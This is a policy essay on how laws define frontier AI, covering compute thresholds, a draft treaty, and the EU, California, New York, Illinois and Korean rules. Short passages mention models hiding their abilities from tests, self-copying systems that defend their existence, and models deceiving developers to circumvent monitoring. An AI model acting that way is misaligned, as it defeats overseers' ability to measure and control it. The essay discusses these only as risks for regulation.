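Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is open to the lawyer's objection, because no inspector could apply it. The draft avoids the problem by adding a presumption that any developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

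The treaty would set its limits by training compute, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing the finished model would be too late for their purposes, because once a dangerous model existed, governments would need much more invasive measures to control how people ran it as well as who trained new ones. They also want to prevent superintelligence from arising by accident, and do not know where the point of no return is. Arms control offers a precedent for a numerical limit. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground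 nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room to argue about what counted as a large test.

The treaty would cover many models that nobody considers superintelligent. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A company that trained another one without permission would be legally presumed to be pursuing a machine capable of destroying humanity, even though it might only want a better customer-service assistant. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

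Since better training methods would gradually weaken a compute limit, the draft also restricts research into those methods and lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Whether these measures are worth their drawbacks depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. But the drafting solves a real problem, because people who would never agree on what superintelligence is could still agree on whether a training run had passed 10^24 operations.

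### Test scores go out of date

A legislature could instead regulate any system that passes a hard test, but this approach can quickly stop working. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning by putting a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

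In March, all frontier models scored near zero on the test, so it could not distinguish between them. By November, one had reached the maximum score, and the test cannot measure how much further such a system improves. A law drafted in the spring with a trigger at 50 percent would have covered no model when its sponsors introduced it and at least one by the time a committee was likely to vote, without anyone having to agree that AGI had arrived.

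Astra's two November scores came from different setups, and a trigger at 80 percent would cover the model on one setup but not the other. If the law specified the standard setup, it would miss abilities that customers could bring out with better tools. If it counted the best result anyone could achieve, a developer could not know that its model was outside the law, because somebody might later find a better setup.

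Another reader of the lawyer's essay described a proposed ban on training any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. The score limit may be intended to halt development at about that level, but it is unrelated to what most people mean by superintelligence. The reader admits that the limits could prove too strict or too permissive, and prefers to err on the side of caution.

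### Triggers set at dangerous abilities

Lawmakers do not need a theory of general intelligence to prohibit AI systems from helping people make a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. Four of them would be plausible legal triggers, though some are easier to test for than others.

Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure. This is probably the easiest definition to use in a law, because evaluators can build an isolated copy of a network and see whether the attack works. But defenders need many of the same skills, so meeting the definition would have to trigger duties such as security and restricted access rather than an automatic ban, which would stop people from finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

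Pandemic AI is AI that can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens. Testing this ability fully would mean making such a pathogen, which nobody should do. Evaluators therefore have to use substitutes, such as difficult virology questions or laboratory work with harmless organisms, and a company can always argue that success on these does not prove the real ability. A sensible statute would apply to any system that passes the substitute test, so that a regulator would not have to prove more than that.

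Self-sustaining AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Evaluators can test some of these abilities in a closed environment, for instance whether a system copies itself to another machine or earns money to pay for its computing. No test can last indefinitely, so a law would need to name a period, perhaps 30 days without human help.

Recursive AI can do all the work of AI research by itself, leading to markedly more advanced systems. As a legal trigger, this definition has a milder form of the flaw in a ban defined by extinction, because officials could confirm that a system meets it only after the system has produced a more advanced one. The law would have to apply earlier, for example when AI does a specified share of a company's research without human review. Officials would need access to the company's internal records to check this.

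All four are better legal triggers than AGI because each identifies a danger and suggests a remedy. They can also apply to a system that is far below human level in other ways. A model that could break into a power grid but could not remember yesterday's conversation would not meet the ten-ability definition, but it would still deserve attention.

Tests for a list of dangerous capabilities have limits that no drafting will remove. The list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Models that recognize tests may hide what they can do, as Bengio warned Canadian senators. Testing a finished model also comes too late to govern its training, which is why Scher and colleagues used compute instead. A workable law would probably use compute to decide which developers must test and the results to decide what they must do next, so it could leave AGI undefined.

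### What the "Super Intelligence" order changes

President Trump's renaming order of 29 September 2026 has given the word "superintelligence" a second meaning in the United States. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order's definition, borrowed from *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, sets no minimum level of ability.

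So the order gives companies no new duties and does not declare that superintelligence exists in the older sense. For now, it mostly creates confusion. In *AI by any other name?*, the attorney Jennifer Dickey (2026) warns organizations that they will have to manage two vocabularies, whose terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context. Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government uses.

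The larger effect could come from Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a statutory definition and say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, which made the deadline 28 November. If Congress adopted the broad meaning, a later bill that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could appear to ban nearly all AI, and opponents would certainly argue that it did. A narrow definition would bring back the measurement problems that Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues struggled with. Sponsors of a ban can protect themselves by defining the word in the bill, as Hawley and Blumenthal did, because a statute's own definition takes precedence over the wording of an executive order.

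## Which systems do the laws now in force cover?

The five main laws on frontier AI all use a training compute threshold, set at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. None relies on a definition of AGI. The European, Californian and Korean rules already apply. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, which will apply from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Risk covered |
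|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of damage, in one incident of a listed kind |
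| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Close to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration every two years | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Close to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours, yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California |
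| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations | Risk management plan, user protection, reports to the government | 22 January 2026 | Safety risks over the system's whole life, with no minimum number of casualties |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts some duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, without an amendment to the Act.

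Since that standard is hard to apply, Article 51 adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model has unusual features and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists.

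In the other four laws, the compute threshold is much closer to a hard boundary. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would face the European presumption but would fall outside the three state laws and the Korean safety rules. California's law would cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP however weak it turned out to be, while in Europe its developer could ask for an exception. If a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP matched the best models, the Commission could designate it, but California would need a new act to cover it.

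Europe's definition of the risk is also much broader than California's. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a risk of 50 deaths, so discrimination on a very large scale could qualify in Europe but not in California.

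The Act's general-purpose rules fit awkwardly with the rest of it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University notes that Europe otherwise treats AI much like a manufactured product, whose maker declares that it conforms to the rules, while general-purpose AI is more of a service. The reported European delay concerns the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring systems, which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025. The proposal did not change the start date for general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

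### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that nobody could update this threshold to include other measures. They expected it to cover routine development as computing got cheaper, and to miss smaller models that gained worrying abilities through better training methods.

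Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, says he vetoed the bill because it was too broad and paid too little attention to risk. But Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was not arguing for leaving frontier AI alone.

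He then convened a working group of experts, whose final report appeared in June 2025 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces SB 53's approach to that report. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they act late. The law is supposed to start by producing information for later laws.

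SB 53 started small. Bennett (2025), in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists its subjects in July 2025 as whistleblowers, foundation models and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also sponsored SB 1047, then expanded it into a transparency bill. The legislature cut it back before passing it, partly by removing the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. An analysis for the California Legislature calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

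SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 mostly in its duties and in which companies have the heavy ones. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. SB 1047's $100 million threshold was for the cost of training a model, whereas SB 53's $500 million threshold is for the yearly revenue of a company and its affiliates. Below the revenue threshold, a frontier developer's transparency report only has to include a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. These developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply only to large developers.

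SB 53 did not fix the problem Newsom had identified, because it still covers only the largest models and takes no account of where people use them. The legislature acknowledged these limits in its findings. It wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but added that those companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, when more legislation might be necessary. California therefore decided to regulate the most advanced models now and leave cheap but dangerous ones for later, which may be sensible if somebody notices in time when those models need regulating.

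The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so a long series of small frauds might not count even if the losses added up to billions. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity too, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so much military use would probably fall outside it.

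### New York and Illinois

New York could have had a stricter law than California's, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that in her memo she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

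The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. After months of negotiations, lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement that New York had passed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* attributes its removal to heavy influence from industry.

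New York kept a provision, absent from California's law, that lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules under the act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws have nearly identical definitions but could diverge in practice, because New York officials can add detail without returning to the legislature.

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, after both chambers passed it almost unanimously, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in the United States.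 The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to copy anything or require them to read the documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Several technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that an audit mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU center considers this argument weak because the audits do not begin until 2028. The delay helps but does not itself produce auditors, and Latham & Watkins expects a shortage because financial auditors may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may have no auditing experience.

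The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the company does not have to show that its model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

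These laws also apply to developers based outside the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes nearly every major frontier developer in the world. The GW center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so the three states together may set something like a national rule.

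### South Korea

South Korea has the only national law of the five, and it both supports and regulates the AI industry. Among the systems it regulates are "high-impact" systems, which are used where mistakes could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, and "high-performance" systems, the Korean equivalent of frontier models. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both, in which case its operator has two sets of duties.

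The 10^26 figure is in the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that accompany the act. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as cumulative training compute, the quantity the American laws use, and this is surely right. The Stimson Center describes it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. Cooley adds that operators of these AI systems may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life.

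Officials described South Korea's safety obligations as a legislative first, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is true only among countries, because the EU's duties for the most capable models had already applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks.

Enforcement of the Korean rules also started leniently. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the science ministry refused to suspend the obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly and suspend fines temporarily. In its first months, the law may do more to clarify for companies what the government expects than to change what they build.

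### Do the duties concern present or future abilities?

Most of the duties concern models that already exist. A transparency report describes a model at its release. Under the European rules, developers test a particular model for dangers. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and in California the incident must usually involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage.

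There is an exception for deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Such a report could warn officials before anyone is hurt. But a developer would probably not have to report a model that broke into an outside database without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer.

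These laws deal with future abilities through the safety framework, in which a large developer sets its own danger thresholds. Suppose a company's framework requires stricter security for any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company has to write this rule down before it has such a model. If it later builds one and ignores the rule, the Attorney General can sue it. The legislature did not have to define the dangerous ability or guess when it would appear.

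A large part of the case for transparency laws is that they can stay relevant as the technology changes. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A rule tied to a particular test can be obsolete within a year, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, but a duty to have a plan and follow it does not go out of date in the same way.

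But the company writes the plan itself. SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds and does not require a developer to stop training or withhold a model that crosses one. A company could also loosen a threshold as its next model approached it, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity might deter some companies. The fine is less likely to, since a million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Illinois's audit would not solve the problem either, because the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass.

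The duties on internal use come closest to dealing with the next generation of models. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company, and state officials could learn about a model the public has not heard of from the summaries of internal risks that the developer sends them. This matters especially for automated AI research, which a company would probably do with its best unreleased model.

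Still, the state receives only a summary, not the assessment itself or the model, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A company that does little assessment will have little to report, although its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use. The European Act regulates a model less if it stays inside the company, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

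Two smaller provisions in SB 53 also extend its coverage. The act counts the compute that a company intends to use on a model it has begun to train, so the law can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The whistleblower protections cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute line, so an employee who found that a small model could help build a weapon could report it. But only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected, so an engineer outside those roles who found the same problem might not be.

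### Federal opposition to the state laws

The federal government could override the three state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York and Illinois completed their laws after the order, and in November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53.

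In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would have gone further, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Congress seemed to have changed direction by early December, since none of the three leading federal proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe would override stronger state laws.

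California and Illinois have also planned for a federal law that does not override theirs. California's Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would let companies follow a federal standard instead of its act only if that standard also required equivalent independent audits. Trump set up a voluntary federal review of new models in June 2026, but it would not meet that condition.

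## How does a training-compute threshold work, and why does it drift away from capability?

Each of the five laws sets a fixed threshold for a model's training compute. A developer can estimate that compute in advance from a few planned quantities. But the threshold doesn't change as developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less compute.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six per parameter per token. N includes only active parameters because many large models use only part of the network for any one token. For a model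 with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them at a time, N is 400 billion.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4 percent below the American threshold of 10^26. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If this takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under California law. The last 5 percent of the compute changed the model's legal status, but it might have changed its abilities a great deal or hardly at all.

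The formula works well when developers publish the inputs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's table of models above 10^25. This is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

If the inputs are secret, an analyst can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the running time. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, the total was about 2.1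 × 10^25 operations, which again agrees with Epoch AI's estimate.

### What goes into the count

SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to a simpler number format. It also counts reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model, which puts the company in the example over the threshold. A startup that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's large model does not become a frontier developer, because the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold.

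The EU AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this includes pretraining (the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text), fine-tuning, and generating artificial training data. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and few companies that adapt a model for their customers use nearly that much.

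The totals leave out the computation a finished model does when it answers questions. This omission seemed small when lawmakers chose the thresholds, but it has since become large.

### Where 10^26 came from

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in July 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted it that October and required developers to report on models above it. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that no model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time. GPT-4, then the best-known model, was trained with about a fifth of that compute.

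The 10^26 threshold was supposed to be temporary. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the Secretary of Commerce was to replace it after consulting others. The order also set a separate threshold for data centers, at 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but by then 10^26 was the standard figure. Maldonado argues that it has no strong technical basis. That seems right if a technical basis means evidence that models become dangerous at about that point. The figure looks more like a round number chosen to exceed the training compute of any existing model.

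There were better reasons to measure compute. Training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and operations can be counted. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and notes that data, algorithms and finished models lack these properties.

Compute also predicted capability fairly well, so a regulator could roughly estimate what a planned model would be able to do. Very few companies could afford the largest training runs, so the rules would apply to companies with legal staff and not to students or small firms. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that a compute threshold is clear. Training runs often differ by factors of ten, so most developers know which side of the threshold they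 are on without a precise measurement.

Regulators still depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari finds that neither the United States nor the European Union has an independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but nobody combines records across providers, and a company that owns its data centers does not appear in them. Software that looks for signs of AI training has been right 95 percent of the time in research settings, though nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide it.

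### How many models have crossed each threshold

The first publicly known model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first in its data. Epoch AI's table lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates this estimate as high in precision because xAI and Elon Musk had disclosed enough about the hardware and training time.

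GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, are also candidates. Some lists put GPT-4.5 above the threshold, including one from May 2026 that CSIS attributes to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's own table from mid-2025 gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. Either way, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a correction that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. A company could also have trained a larger model earlier without telling anyone.

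The mid-2025 table lists 33 models above 10^25. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 more, so the true number might have been as high as 55. When a developer publishes too little for a direct estimate, the researchers estimate compute from the model's test scores. They checked this method on models whose compute they knew, and it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. With errors this large, a regulator without access to company records would find it hard to challenge a developer who claimed to be just under the limit.

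Forecasters expect the totals to grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that the share used to train released models would fall from 40 percent to 30 percent. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch AI instead based its forecast on spending on the largest training run, the price and speed of chips, and the number of notable models released each year.

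| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, spending on the largest cluster of chips stalls at $30 billion, and only three models a year come close to the largest model. In the optimistic scenario, the cluster costs about $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come that close.

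These are not quite forecasts of how many models the laws will cover, because both leave out models that companies never announce and do not count adapted versions separately. But they include models sold only in China, which the EU and the American states would not regulate.

Epoch AI forecast about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but in May CSIS could list only three that were publicly known. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. Another part may be that OpenAI stopped making each model larger than the last. According to Transformer, a GPT-5 that continued the trend of earlier releases would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, partly because it did not have enough chips. A 10^27 FLOP run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips it owned.

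That pause seems to have ended in 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts that year's largest models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the American threshold, though this is an outsider's guess. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest model at any given time uses one twenty-fifth as much compute as the largest model two years later.

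A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a law would stay narrow, but it would drop older models that may still be dangerous.

### How fast the compute behind an ability falls

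Meanwhile, the amount of training compute needed to reach any given ability falls as developers find better training methods and data. If it falls threefold every year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take a twenty-seventh of that, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three years. A developer could then build a model as capable as one trained at California's threshold and stay below even the European threshold.

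Threefold a year was a reasonable assumption until recently. It comes from a 2024 study of pretraining by Epoch AI researchers, and similar figures from other sources seemed to support it. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, the study's lead author, Anson Ho, gives a much higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The choice of rate makes a large difference over a few years.

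| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | What a 10^26 ability would take after three years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's interval | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

A legislature that used the best guess would assume that a threshold of 10^26 loses its original meaning in about a year. California took longer than that to get from SB 1047's veto to SB 53 taking effect.

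Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. Few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that improvement happened every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies this general method to many levels of ability. Weighting the levels by judgment gives a yearly rate of 60-fold, while taking the median gives 16-fold. Statistical models avoid some of the noise, but they usually rely on the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. A critic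 calculated that this assumption could have made one of Ho's estimates nine times too high.

It is also unclear where such gains could come from. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design. Ho thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. Some may also come from improvements that work better in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the modern type of network needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny compared with the ones that laws cover, so the exact pattern may not hold at that scale.

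If gains depend on scale, a developer with a small budget would not get all of them. The last column of the table is then probably safer than the one before it, because going from 10^26 to 10^25 still leaves a developer doing a large run, while reaching the same ability with 10^23 might be much harder. Better data could help a small developer more, particularly one that can buy or copy a larger model's output.

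Figures from late 2026 suggest that even Ho's estimate could be out of date. OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss can fall because of larger training runs as well as better methods, and OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model, so the figures do not provide a new estimate.

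In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research to several larger runs in quick succession. This would produce the same sharp bend in the chart without any lasting increase in efficiency. The explanation fits the history of GPT-5 well and seems at least as likely as a new permanent rate. A lawmaker who has to pick a number today should probably use tenfold, though the true figure could plausibly be threefold or thirtyfold.

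### Falling prices are a different measure

Articles about AI often quote much larger yearly declines, but many of these are declines in the price of using a model. Epoch AI reports that the price of getting answers at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given benchmark result. Prices can drop because chips get cheaper, because competition reduces a company's profit margin, or because the company runs its models more efficiently. None of these changes the total compute used to train an existing model.

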